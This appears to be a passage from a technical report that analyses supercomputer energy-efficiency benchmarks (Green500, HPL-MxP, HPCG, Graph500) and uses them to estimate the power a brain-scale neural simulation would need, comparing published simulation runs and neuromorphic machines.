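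KAIROS may not stay at the top of the Green500 for long, because only machines on the TOP500 are eligible and KAIROS is near the bottom of that list. It runs at 3.05 petaflop/s, and the slowest machine on the June list ran at 2.66. By November KAIROS had slipped to 471st. Once faster newcomers push it past 500th, the best figure on the Green500 will fall, even though no computer will have become less efficient.

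### Listed speed, listed power and listed efficiency

Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power ought to give its listed efficiency. It does not:

3.05 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 46,000 W = 6.63 × 10^10 operations per joule, or 66.3 GFLOPS/W

The listed efficiency is 73.28, which is 11% higher. Rounding can't account for this, because any power that rounds to 46 kilowatts gives between 65.6 and 67.0. To reach 73.28 at its listed speed, KAIROS would have to draw 41.6 kilowatts. Several other machines have the same gap, as figures from TOP500's June table show:

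| Machine | Speed (petaflop/s) | Power (kW) | Speed ÷ power (GFLOPS/W) | Listed efficiency (GFLOPS/W) | Listed figure higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 3.05 | 46 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 11% |
| Levante GPU extension | 6.75 | 110 | 61.4 | 69.4 | 13% |
| ROMEO-2025 | 9.86 | 160 | 61.6 | 70.9 | 15% |
| Capella | 24.06 | 445 | 54.1 | 68.1 | 26% |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | 175.3 | 4,159 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 15% |
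| HPC7 | 571.5 | 8,735 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 0% |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 15,794 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 29,685 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 0% |

Nine of the ten most efficient machines have a listed power. For eight of them, the listed efficiency is clearly higher than the listed speed divided by the listed power. The exception is Portage, in tenth place. Seven of the ten fastest computers are among the hundred most efficient, and the two figures agree for all seven. The gap among the most efficient machines existed before KAIROS. JEDI, which led the Green500 in November 2024, had a listed speed of 4.50 petaflop/s and a listed power of 67 kilowatts in TOP500's table. Dividing them gives 67.2 gigaflops per watt, but its listed efficiency was 72.73.

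The most likely explanation is that many entries combine two runs. An operator runs HPL as fast as the machine will go to rank high on the TOP500, then slows the processors and runs it again to rank high on the Green500. The table would then list the speed and power of the fast run beside the efficiency of the slower one. TOP500's commentary on the list does not mention the mismatch, so this is an inference, though it fits the physics well.

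A chip's switching circuits use power roughly in proportion to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a chip running at a lower clock speed can also work at a lower voltage. If an operator cuts both by 5%, the power falls to 0.95³, or about 86%, while HPL runs about 5% slower. For KAIROS that would mean about 2.89 petaflop/s at 39.4 kilowatts, or 73.4 GFLOPS/W, almost exactly the listed figure. Real machines gain less from a given cut, since the power used by memory and network equipment and lost to leakage current (which flows even when a circuit is idle) does not shrink in the same way. On the same simple assumption, Capella's 26% would take a cut of about 11% in both clock speed and voltage, and more in practice.

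The pattern across machine sizes also fits. Operators of a small machine like KAIROS can easily repeat a run and try dozens of settings in an afternoon. A full run on an exascale machine can occupy the whole system for hours, so its operators have to use one measured run for both the TOP500 and the Green500.

Separate runs do not explain every discrepancy. The speed and power listed for Tillicum, at the University of Washington, give 61.5 GFLOPS/W, but its listed efficiency is only 47.3. Operators would tune a separate efficiency run to raise the figure, not lower it, so one of the three numbers is probably wrong or out of date. The listed efficiency of Helios GPU in Poland also seems out of date. Its operators tripled the number of cores between June and November 2026, and its speed rose from about 19 to over 53 petaflop/s, yet its listed efficiency stayed at 66.95 to the second decimal.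 The June figure was more likely carried over than measured again, since a new measurement would be unlikely to match it so exactly. Günsch instead takes the unchanged figure to mean that the upgrade did not affect the hardware's efficiency.

The order would change a good deal if the machines were ranked by speed divided by power. KAIROS would still come first with 66.3, but Portage, with 66.2, would be level with it within rounding. HPC7, an Italian oil company's machine about 190 times as fast as KAIROS, would be close behind with 65.4. JUPITER would move up from 17th to about seventh.

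### Why small machines rank higher

TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to decrease slightly as systems get larger, so the smaller of two technically identical machines has an advantage. It cites this as the reason ROMEO-2025 trails KAIROS.

Larger machines are likely to be less energy-efficient on HPL because the benchmark divides its matrix among the processors, and at every stage of the elimination some of them must send results to the others. With more processors, more messages are sent over longer distances, more switches and cables draw power, and processors spend more time waiting for the slowest one. JUPITER uses the same design as KAIROS and has 368 times as many cores, but it is only 328 times as fast, so each core delivers about 11% less performance.

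Most of the apparent loss of efficiency with size on this hardware seems to come from how operators ran the benchmark. JUPITER's listed 63.3 gigaflops per watt is 14% below KAIROS's 73.3, but if the KAIROS figure comes from a slowed-down run, that comparison mixes two kinds of measurement. When efficiency is calculated as speed divided by power for both, JUPITER is only 4% to 5% behind KAIROS. It is also ahead of both ROMEO-2025 and Levante, which are about a hundredth of its size or less.

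Machines that use AMD's MI300A accelerator give a cleaner test, because for the ones below the listed speed, power and efficiency all agree. They share the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise cabinet design too:

| Machine | Cores | Speed (petaflop/s) | Efficiency (GFLOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portage | 129,024 | 24.5 | 66.3 |
| rzAdams | 129,024 | 24.4 | 62.8 |
| Tuolumne | 1,161,216 | 208.1 | 61.4 |
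| HPC7 | 3,461,472 | 571.5 | 65.4 |
| El Capitan | 11,340,000 | 1,809 | 60.9 |

El Capitan is 74 times as fast as Portage and 8% less efficient, possibly because of its size, but HPC7 is 23 times as fast as Portage and only about 1% less efficient. rzAdams has exactly as many cores as Portage and is 5% less efficient. Software, settings and measurement can make two machines of the same size differ in efficiency nearly as much as a small machine and an exascale one.

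Machines with the same listed design can differ greatly in efficiency. Santos Dumont, in Brazil, has the same listed design as KAIROS and JUPITER, including the network. It runs at 14.3 petaflop/s, a seventieth of JUPITER's speed, and its efficiency is 45.8 GFLOPS/W. If small size were what made a machine efficient, Santos Dumont would be near the top of the list.

Small machines are also far more numerous, with hundreds on the list running at a few petaflop/s and only five exceeding 10^18 FLOP/s. Even if efficiency did not depend on size, the highest figure would almost certainly belong to a small machine.

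### The figure to use for a large machine

A forecaster should estimate a planned large machine's efficiency from an existing large machine with similar processors, dividing its listed speed by its listed power. This ratio uses the power the machine drew while running at its listed speed. On the 2026 lists, the best candidates are HPC7 at 65, JUPITER at 63 and El Capitan at 61 GFLOPS/W. For a new machine of that size, 60 GFLOPS/W is a sensible starting figure, and KAIROS's 73 is an optimistic one.

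The figure of 60 gigaflops per watt assumes a builder who can buy the most efficient processors available. LineShine, built on a Chinese processor, reaches 52, and Aurora, an American machine of the same scale as JUPITER, reaches 26. A forecast for a country or company without access to the most efficient processors should start lower than 60.

For the middle target of 10^18 operations per second, a machine would need 16.7 megawatts of IT power at 60 GFLOPS/W and 13.6 megawatts at 73.28 GFLOPS/W. The 3-megawatt difference matters for the electricity bill and could decide whether a particular site can host the machine. Both results assume that every operation is in FP64, which few of the brain estimates require.

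The builder of a large machine could also slow its processors to lower the electricity bill, but would then have to buy more chips to reach the same target speed. The efficiency figure of a slowed-down machine is therefore appropriate only for a forecast that includes the cost of the extra chips.

### Common misreadings

Some people overstate a machine's efficiency by dividing its peak speed by its power. Peak speed is what the processors could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy, and the TOP500 table lists it beside the measured speed. El Capitan's peak of 2,821 petaflop/s would give 95 GFLOPS/W, but the machine achieves 61 on HPL, a benchmark that suits it about as well as any.

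The top of the list is also a poor guide to ordinary machines. Perlmutter was the hundredth most efficient system in June 2026, with 26.9 GFLOPS/W. The remaining 400 machines on the TOP500 were less efficient or had no efficiency figure.

Small changes between editions mean very little. The leader's figure rose less than 1%, from 72.73 in November 2024 to 73.28 two years later, while the choice of run can alter a figure by more than 10%. Comparisons over many years are safer. The leader in November 2012, Beacon, achieved 2.5, and changes in the measurement rules could not account for the nearly thirtyfold rise since then.

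The top of the Green500 can stay unchanged even while chips improve, because the list includes only machines whose owners chose to run HPL and submit the result. Companies that build large AI clusters often don't submit one, because the ranking is of little use to them and running the benchmark takes the machine away from paying work.

Finally, a machine can rank low because the benchmark doesn't suit its chips. Nano4-b, a Taiwanese machine with Nvidia's B200 accelerators, came 91st in June with 31.5 GFLOPS/W, less than half the figure for KAIROS, whose chips are a generation older. Nvidia designed the B200 mainly for AI, which uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and gave it comparatively little circuitry for the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL requires.

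## Adjusting the benchmark figure to brain-like work

At 60 GFLOPS/W, a large machine uses about 17 picojoules for each FP64 operation in HPL. Brain-like work would need far fewer bits per number, which lowers the energy per operation. It would also reuse each number far less after fetching it from memory, which raises the energy per operation. On the same supercomputer, the energy per operation can fall to about a ninth of the HPL figure or rise to about a hundred times that figure.

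### Why a synapse does not need 64 bits

If a synapse's strength stores 4.7 bits, the minimum in the study Carlsmith used, it has about 26 distinguishable values (2^4.7). Nearly all the digits of an FP64 number would then represent differences too small for the synapse to store.

Palmer (2020), in *Human Creativity and Consciousness*, makes a more general case for using fewer bits. In an approximate calculation, such as a simulation of turbulent air, the last digits of each number carry no information, but the computer still spends energy calculating and moving them. Palmer suggests lowering the voltage wherever a program can tolerate mistakes, and moving only the bits that stand out from the noise. Brain simulation seems a good candidate for this approach because the brain's thin nerve fibres are noisy too. However, Palmer includes no energy measurements to support the argument.

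Learning may need more bits per synaptic weight than running the network does. Suppose a computer stores a weight as one of 256 steps, and learning should raise it by a tenth of a step a thousand times. Rounding to the nearest step discards every change, so the weight stays the same when it should rise by 100 steps. Palmer remedies systematic rounding errors by filling the missing digits with noise. If the computer instead rounds up at random one time in ten, the weight rises by about 100 steps.

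Low-precision arithmetic takes little energy on AI accelerators. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion FP16 or 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second at up to 700 watts, which works out to about 0.7 and 0.35 picojoules per operation. Nvidia's headline speeds are twice as high because they assume that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

Ratings like these describe one chip at its peak, and a whole machine uses more energy per operation. According to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, LineShine's LX2 processor delivers 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second at 690 watts, or 11.4 picojoules per operation. The whole machine uses 19.2 picojoules per operation on HPL, about 1.7 times as much, because it reaches only 80% of its peak speed and its 45,360 processors account for only about 31 of its 42 megawatts. With the same increase, a machine built from H100s would use about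 1.2 picojoules per FP16 operation and 0.6 per FP8 operation.

### HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark

HPL-MxP measures how much a whole machine gains from low precision. It uses the same kind of problem as HPL, but the operator may do most of the arithmetic in fewer bits and then correct the result.

To see how the repair works, take 7x = 22 and suppose the computer can only divide to one digit. Its first answer is x = 3. Multiplying back exactly gives 21, which is 1 too small, so it divides 1 by 7, gets 0.1, and corrects x to 3.1. The remaining error of 0.3 gives a further correction of 0.04, and the next error, 0.02, gives 0.003. Four one-digit divisions have produced 3.143, and the true answer is 3.1429 to four decimal places. The exact multiplications are few compared with the work of eliminating the unknowns, so nearly all the arithmetic can be done at low precision.

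The speeds below come from TOP500 (2026). TOP500 lists power only for HPL, so the last column assumes that HPL-MxP draws the same power.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Speedup | HPL (pJ per operation) | HPL-MxP (pJ per operation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 38.2 | 3.3 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 2.2 |
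| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 19.2 | 5.3 |

El Capitan's 1.8 picojoules per operation corresponds to 563 GFLOPS/W, about nine times the 60 GFLOPS/W that is a reasonable figure for a large machine on HPL. LineShine gains much less from low precision because it has no accelerators built for it.

CHIE-4, a machine at the Japanese company SoftBank that uses Nvidia's B200, has the largest speedup, 24.4. Much of that speedup comes from the B200's weak FP64 performance, which lowers the baseline. If CHIE-4 reaches 31.5 GFLOPS/W on HPL, as the Taiwanese B200 machine Nano4-b does, its mixed-precision figure is about 770 GFLOPS/W. That is less than 40% better than El Capitan's, although the speedup is more than twice as large. A forecaster should therefore compare picojoules per operation, and never apply one machine's speedup to another machine's HPL figure.

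### The energy cost of moving data

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published energy estimates that chip designers still quote. On the chips of the time, adding two 32-bit whole numbers took about 0.1 picojoules, and fetching 64 bits from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. In the newer figures that Dally and colleagues reviewed, the addition takes a fifth as much energy and the fetch takes about the same, so the ratio between them has risen from at least 13,000 to about 64,000.

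This gap doesn't show up in HPL because HPL works through its matrix in blocks a few hundred numbers wide, so each number it fetches is used in hundreds of operations. Synaptic weights offer much less chance for reuse. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the computer has to find that synapse's weight among at least 10^14 others and add it to a running total. It may not need that weight again for several seconds, and the next weight it needs may be in another part of memory or on another machine.

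The fastest memory on LineShine's processor supplies 4 terabytes a second, or 500 billion 8-byte numbers, while the processor's arithmetic units can perform 60.3 trillion operations a second. To run at full speed, the units have to use each number about 120 times. A program that needed a new number for every operation would run at 0.83% of the chip's peak speed.

### HPCG

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) comes close to that case. It solves equations for points on a three-dimensional grid, where each point depends only on its immediate neighbours. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, so the program stores only the nonzero ones, along with their positions, and uses each for a single multiplication and addition before moving on.

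TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first with 22.0 petaflop/s, compared with 2,198 on HPL. The HPCG result is 0.80% of the machine's peak speed, close to the 0.83% expected from its memory bandwidth.

Dividing the power each machine draws on HPL by its speed on each benchmark gives the energy per operation. The figures in the HPCG column are probably somewhat too high, since idle arithmetic units draw less power than busy ones.

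| Machine | HPL (pJ per operation) | HPCG (pJ per operation) | HPCG ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | 15.3 | 1,470 | 96 |
| El Capitan | 16.4 | 1,710 | 104 |
| Frontier | 18.2 | 1,750 | 96 |
| Fugaku | 67.6 | 1,870 | 28 |
| LineShine | 19.2 | 1,920 | 100 |
| Alps | 16.4 | 1,940 | 118 |
| Aurora | 38.2 | 6,890 | 180 |

Apart from Aurora, the machines use between about 1,500 and 1,900 picojoules per HPCG operation, roughly the energy of one memory fetch. This range includes Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020 that uses four times as much energy per operation as El Capitan on HPL. The clear efficiency gains on the Green500 are almost absent on HPCG, so a forecast that applies the Green500's rate of improvement to memory-bound work is likely to be too optimistic.

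Reaching a high share of peak speed, which some people take as a sign that a machine suits irregular work, can simply mean that the machine has little arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth. In the November 2025 HPCG results, Aurora reached 0.3% of its peak, Fugaku 3.0% and Japan's Earth Simulator 5.6%. Fugaku's share is five times El Capitan's, yet it uses slightly more energy per operation.

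HPCG also needs less long-distance communication than a brain simulation would. Its grid lets an operator keep neighbouring points on the same processor, so few messages have to travel far. Neurons send many of their signals to distant parts of the brain, so a simulation would have to send many messages between processors however the neurons were divided among them.

### The Green Graph500

The Graph500 benchmark tests that kind of traffic. It builds a large random network, starts at one point, and follows links outwards until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links (edges) followed per second, or TEPS, the unit AI Impacts used for the brain. The Green Graph500, which Graph500 first published in June 2013, ranks machines by edges per joule. The benchmark does no arithmetic on decimal numbers, so its results can be compared with the brain without using FLOPs.

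AI Impacts estimates the brain's performance at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. At 20 watts, that is 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 edges per joule. The table compares this range with runs of very different sizes, taken from Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), the main Graph500 list, and NVIDIA's account of its record run.

| Run | Edges in the network | Edges per second | Energy per edge (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
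| Tianhe-HNU, one server | 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 45 |
| Tianhe Exa-node Prototype, one server | 1.7 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 158 |
| TSUBAME4.0, 128 servers | 3.4 × 10^10 | 5.4 × 10^12 | 74,000 |
| CoreWeave cluster, 8,192 H100s | 3.5 × 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 14,000 |
| Frontier | 1.8 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^13 | 830,000 |
| Human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 | 0.03 to 1 |

The CoreWeave figure counts only the GPUs, at their rated 700 watts, and Frontier's uses its HPL power.

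On the official ranking, the brain is 45 to 1,300 times more efficient than the best computer, far less than the million-fold gap in power. But this comparison favors the computer, because the winning network fits inside one server and has about a hundred-thousandth as many links as the brain has synapses, even by a low estimate of the synapse count.

The server can't have followed every link, because reading 1.8 trillion links a second would need more memory bandwidth than LineShine's processor has, even at four bytes a link. Fast programs skip most of the links. Once a search has reached most of the network, the program checks each remaining point's neighbours only until it finds one that the search has already reached. The benchmark still counts the links the program skipped. A simulation of neurons can't skip links this way, because every arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's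 total.

The power measurements are also questionable. Tianhe-HNU's entry gives 83 watts for a server with 64 processor cores, which looks very low. The Green list gives 394 kilowatts for TSUBAME4.0 and the main list gives 885, for what appears to be the same run. In Graph500's *November 2022 Green* (2022), the leader for large networks followed 33 billion edges per joule. Three years later that system was no longer on the list, and the new leader's result, 6.3 billion, had ranked fourth in 2022.

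The CoreWeave run is the most useful for forecasting the power needs of a brain-scale computer. Its network has a third as many links as the low estimate of the brain's synapse count, and its speed falls within the brain's estimated range. At 14,000 picojoules per edge, matching the brain's TEPS would take between 0.3 and 8 megawatts, plus the power drawn by the rest of the cluster.

### One machine on all four benchmarks

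Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has a result on every benchmark. TOP500 lists its HPL power as 24.6 megawatts.

| Benchmark | Speed | Energy per operation (pJ) | Relative to HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | 11.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| HPL | 1.353 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 18.2 | 1 |
| HPCG | 1.405 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 1,750 | 96 |
| Graph500 | 2.97 × 10^13 edges/s | 830,000 | 46,000 |

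Using one power figure for all four adds a comparatively small error. *El Capitan*, an online profile of that machine, gives 30 megawatts for HPL and 34.8 at peak, a difference of 16%.

Software explains part of the Graph500 result. Almost all of Frontier's computing power is in its GPUs, but it ran a program derived from the one used on Fugaku, which has no GPUs. The CoreWeave cluster used about a sixtieth as much energy per edge as Frontier.

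Frontier also undermines AI Impacts' conversion of the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s, which relied on a ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS in older supercomputers. Frontier's ratio is 46,000, which would raise the brain's requirement to between 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The ratio rose because computer makers have added arithmetic much faster than they have improved communication, so it reflects the design of computers and not the needs of the brain.

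### Which adjustment suits which target

The gain from low precision and the penalty from memory can't simply be multiplied, because for memory-bound work FP8 helps mainly by reducing bandwidth: a one-byte weight takes an eighth as much as an eight-byte one. HPCG's hundredfold penalty shrinks to about twelvefold if the program can read the weights in order. If it has to read them in scattered order, most of that saving disappears, because memory delivers data in blocks of many bytes and the program uses only a small part of each.

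These multipliers apply to the 60 GFLOPS/W figure. They are rough judgements from the benchmarks above.

| Target (FLOP/s) | Multiplier | Efficiency (GFLOPS/W) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.01 to 20 | 0.6 to 1,200 | 0.8 kW to 1.7 MW |
| 10^18 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.6 to 6 | 170 MW to 1.7 GW |
| 10^22 | 0.1 to 2 | 6 to 120 | 83 GW to 1.7 TW |

The 10^15 target has the widest range because it doesn't specify which program the computer runs. The best case takes El Capitan's ninefold gain from mixed precision and doubles it for FP8. This assumes that the program reuses its weights as heavily as HPL-MxP reuses its data. AI companies reuse weights a good deal by serving many users at once, so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them.

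A single artificial brain running alone could not share its weights in this way. If each one-byte weight were used for one multiplication and one addition, LineShine's processor would reach about 12 GFLOPS/W, a multiplier of 0.2. In the worst case, the computer would reproduce the brain's own traffic, which the middle estimate puts at about 10^14 synaptic events per second. At the CoreWeave cluster's 14,000 picojoules per event, this would take 1.4 megawatts, about 80 times what the HPL figure implies.

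The memory penalty always applies to the 10^18 FLOP/s target, which updates every synapse every millisecond and so requires reading at least 10^18 bytes per second. LineShine's processor uses 172 picojoules for each byte it reads from its fastest memory, so these reads would take 172 megawatts. Using ten operations per update instead of one would raise the target to 10^19 FLOP/s but add only a few megawatts of FP8 arithmetic, because the number of bytes would stay the same. Skipping the silent synapses, as chips that imitate neurons do, would take much less power. Even at 10^15 events per second and 14,000 picojoules per event, the total would be 14 megawatts.

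HPL is a fairer guide for the 10^22 figure. A Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks four changing quantities and needs roughly 120 operations to advance them by one time step, or about 30 operations per quantity. That is a quarter of what LineShine's processor needs to stay busy, but far more than in HPCG. The equations may also need 32 or 64 bits, because small errors can build up over thousands of steps a second, so lower precision would at most halve the power, to 83 gigawatts.

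## Checking the figure against machines that simulate neurons

Several teams have run simulations with about as many synapses as a human brain. The estimates above can be tested against the energy their machines used to simulate each second of neural activity.

If a machine draws P watts and takes s seconds to simulate one second of activity, each simulated second uses P × s joules. A machine that ran in real time with the same energy per simulated second would need P × s watts. The supercomputer power figures below were measured on the HPL benchmark and scaled down for runs that used only part of the machine. The simulations probably drew somewhat less power than HPL, so the results are slightly too high.

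### IBM's run on Sequoia

The best-known calculation of this kind uses Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time. They ran 500 steps of one millisecond each, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes. Sequoia drew 7.9 megawatts:

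7.9 MW × 1,542 ≈ 12,200 MW, or 12.2 gigawatts

That is nearly 300 times what LineShine draws. But the network simulated a computer chip, IBM's TrueNorth, and Wong and colleagues point out that it was not a model of a human brain. TrueNorth groups neurons into blocks of 256 and gives each block a grid of 256 × 256 synapses. The team simulated 2.084 billion blocks to reach 10^14 synapses, a target set by the US defence research agency DARPA. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with more than a thousand in a human brain.

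The real chip, which IBM produced in 2014, holds 4,096 blocks and runs in real time on about 70 milliwatts. The network simulated on Sequoia would fill about 509,000 of these chips, which together would draw about 36 kilowatts, not counting the power to connect them. The 12 gigawatts is therefore about 340,000 times what the purpose-built chips alone would need to run the same network.

### Why multiplying by the slowdown can mislead

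The 12-gigawatt estimate assumes that 1,542 Sequoias would run the network 1,542 times as fast as one. Each node (one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) held about 21,000 blocks of neurons. If the network were spread over 1,542 machines, each node would hold about 14, and 150 million nodes would have to exchange spikes every millisecond. Waiting for messages would take most of the time, so running the network in real time would need more than 12 gigawatts, if it were possible at all.

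Recent measurements show this effect on a smaller scale. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated half a human brain on LineShine. Doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast, so each simulated second took roughly 30% more energy.

Extrapolating from a smaller network is no more reliable. Earlier in 2012, *Compass*, by Preissl, Wong and colleagues, reported a run of the same software on 16 racks of the hardware used in Sequoia, which had 96. The run simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time. Multiplying a sixth of Sequoia's power by 388 gives an estimate of 0.51 gigawatts for real-time simulation. Scaling that up to 137 trillion synapses gives 4.4 gigawatts, compared with 12.2 gigawatts from the larger run.

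Newer hardware, however, would lower the 12.2-gigawatt figure. Sequoia managed about 2 GFLOPS/W on HPL, and a large machine now reaches 60. The simulation would need about 420 megawatts today if its efficiency had improved as much as HPL's. Efficiency has improved less for memory-bound programs. Japan's K computer, which dates from 2011, used about 21,000 picojoules per HPCG operation, and LineShine uses 1,920. That elevenfold improvement would reduce the 12.2 gigawatts to about 1.1.

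### Other runs

In 2013, 82,944 of the K computer's processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network with 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that operated the machine. The simulation ran 2,400 times slower than real time and included about a tenth as many synapses as a human brain.

Graphics processors have since greatly reduced the resources needed to simulate neurons. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 32 areas of a macaque's visual system, with each area represented by one square millimetre of cortex. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and 32 Nvidia V100 processors ran it about 15 times slower than real time.

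The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku is the most detailed. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute, an American research institute that worked on it with Japanese partners. Anton Arkhipov, an investigator there, told GeekWire (2025) that the model divides every neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage, and that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

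The last column of the table scales each run to 10^14 synapses at the same energy per synapse. The macaque row counts only the GPUs, at 300 watts each.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Power during the run | Power for real time | Scaled to 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 racks of Blue Gene/Q, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 | 1.3 MW | 0.51 GW | 3.2 GW |
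| Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | 7.9 MW | 12.2 GW | 8.9 GW |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | 11.9 MW | 28 GW | 270 GW |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 | 9.6 kW | 0.14 MW | 0.6 GW |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | 27 MW | 0.88 GW | 3,400 GW |

The figures in the last column vary more than 5,000-fold. The date of the run explains little of this, since the lowest and highest figures both come from 2025. The choice of model matters more. In IBM's network, a spike travels to one block and fans out there to up to 256 neighbouring synapses, which takes few messages. The software on the K computer allows any neuron to connect to any other, so a spike may have to reach synapses scattered across the whole machine.

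### What the mouse cortex implies for detailed models

Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for the Fugaku run on 145,728 nodes. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, so it required 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. The deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron needed about 20 billion, which is surprisingly close for such a different method. At 26 billion per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, within a factor of five of the 10^22 target.

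Fugaku used more energy per operation in the simulation than expected, about 3,750 picojoules, compared with 68 on HPL and 1,870 on HPCG. The estimate of 83 gigawatts to 1.7 terawatts for the 10^22 target assumed that detailed neuron models reach at least a tenth of HPL's efficiency, but this one reached less than a fiftieth on Fugaku. At that energy per operation, 10^22 FLOP/s would take 37 terawatts, and the 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s implied by the run would take about 8. Krauss's 10 terawatts is therefore about right for this particular way of copying a mind, although it looked absurd as the power needed for a computer as capable as one.

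Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, meaning in its memory. A macaque model would have 670 times as many neurons as the mouse model and, at the same level of detail, would run about 21,000 times slower than real time.

### Runs at the scale of a human brain

JUPITER, the German exascale machine, is often mentioned as the first that will simulate a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues calculate that it could hold a network of 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. They tested their software on up to 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, where the largest network had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

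For larger sizes, the researchers did a dry run in which four GPUs each built the share of the network they would hold if thousands of others were present. This shows how much memory the network needs and how long it takes to build. The dry run sent no spikes, so it does not measure simulation speed or energy use. Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a 2026 article about the project, also describes the full simulation as still to come.

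Feng and colleagues simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. They based the number of neurons in each region, and the strength of the connections between regions, on brain scans. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, a simple model that adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold.

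Their paper doesn't give the number of seconds of brain activity they simulated, so the power needed to run in real time can't be calculated. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds. The nodes used would draw about 34 megawatts on HPL, and at that power the computation would use about 100 gigajoules. Running in real time would take 10 gigawatts if the simulation covered ten seconds of activity, or 1 gigawatt if it covered a hundred.

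The run is still a good test of efficiency. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s at 34 megawatts, which is 0.71 GFLOPS/W, or 1,400 picojoules per operation. LineShine uses 1,920 picojoules per operation on HPCG and 19 on HPL. The program reached 0.012 of the 60 GFLOPS/W starting figure, which supports the multiplier of 0.01 for memory-bound work.

Much of the difficulty is in sending messages. A supercomputer's network works best with packets of several kilobytes, but the average message in this simulation was 357 bytes, enough to use about 4% of a link's capacity. The team therefore bundled messages that were heading the same way. Because of the delays in real nerve fibres, many spikes had dozens of time steps to arrive, so the team could also send messages while the processors were busy with other work. These methods made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication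 software.

The whole-brain model needs the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, which draw about 8.6 megawatts however slowly the simulation runs.

### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips are built from units that behave like neurons. They store synapses next to the circuits that use them, so they access main memory far less often than conventional chips. They use energy mainly when a spike arrives, so a silent synapse uses little. TrueNorth was an early example. Four newer systems are discussed most often as brain-scale machines, and their headline figures are capacities or targets announced by their builders.

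| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2.6 kW at most | Capacity of a machine delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the US |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University, 2025) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2 kW | Capacity of a finished machine with 960 chips |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Dresden and Manchester) | 150 to 180 million | varies with the program | not stated | Capacity of the machine delivered to Sandia in 2025; the target for the largest one is several billion neurons |
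| DeepSouth (Western Sydney University) | not stated | not stated | not stated | Design target of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, announced in 2023 |

SpiNNaker 2 uses many small conventional processors, so researchers can program almost any neuron model on it. DeepSouth uses chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. Its target of 228 trillion operations per second is about twice the middle estimate of 10^14 synaptic events per second for the brain, which explains the news reports of a computer to rival the brain. The comparison covers only operations per second, and the builders set the target before the machine existed.

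Neuron counts make the Intel and Zhejiang machines look closer to a brain than they are. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points or 1,000 Darwin Monkeys, and either collection would draw about 2 megawatts. That is far below any of the supercomputer figures, and many existing sites could supply it. But the 2 megawatts doesn't include the power needed to send spikes between the hundreds of machines.

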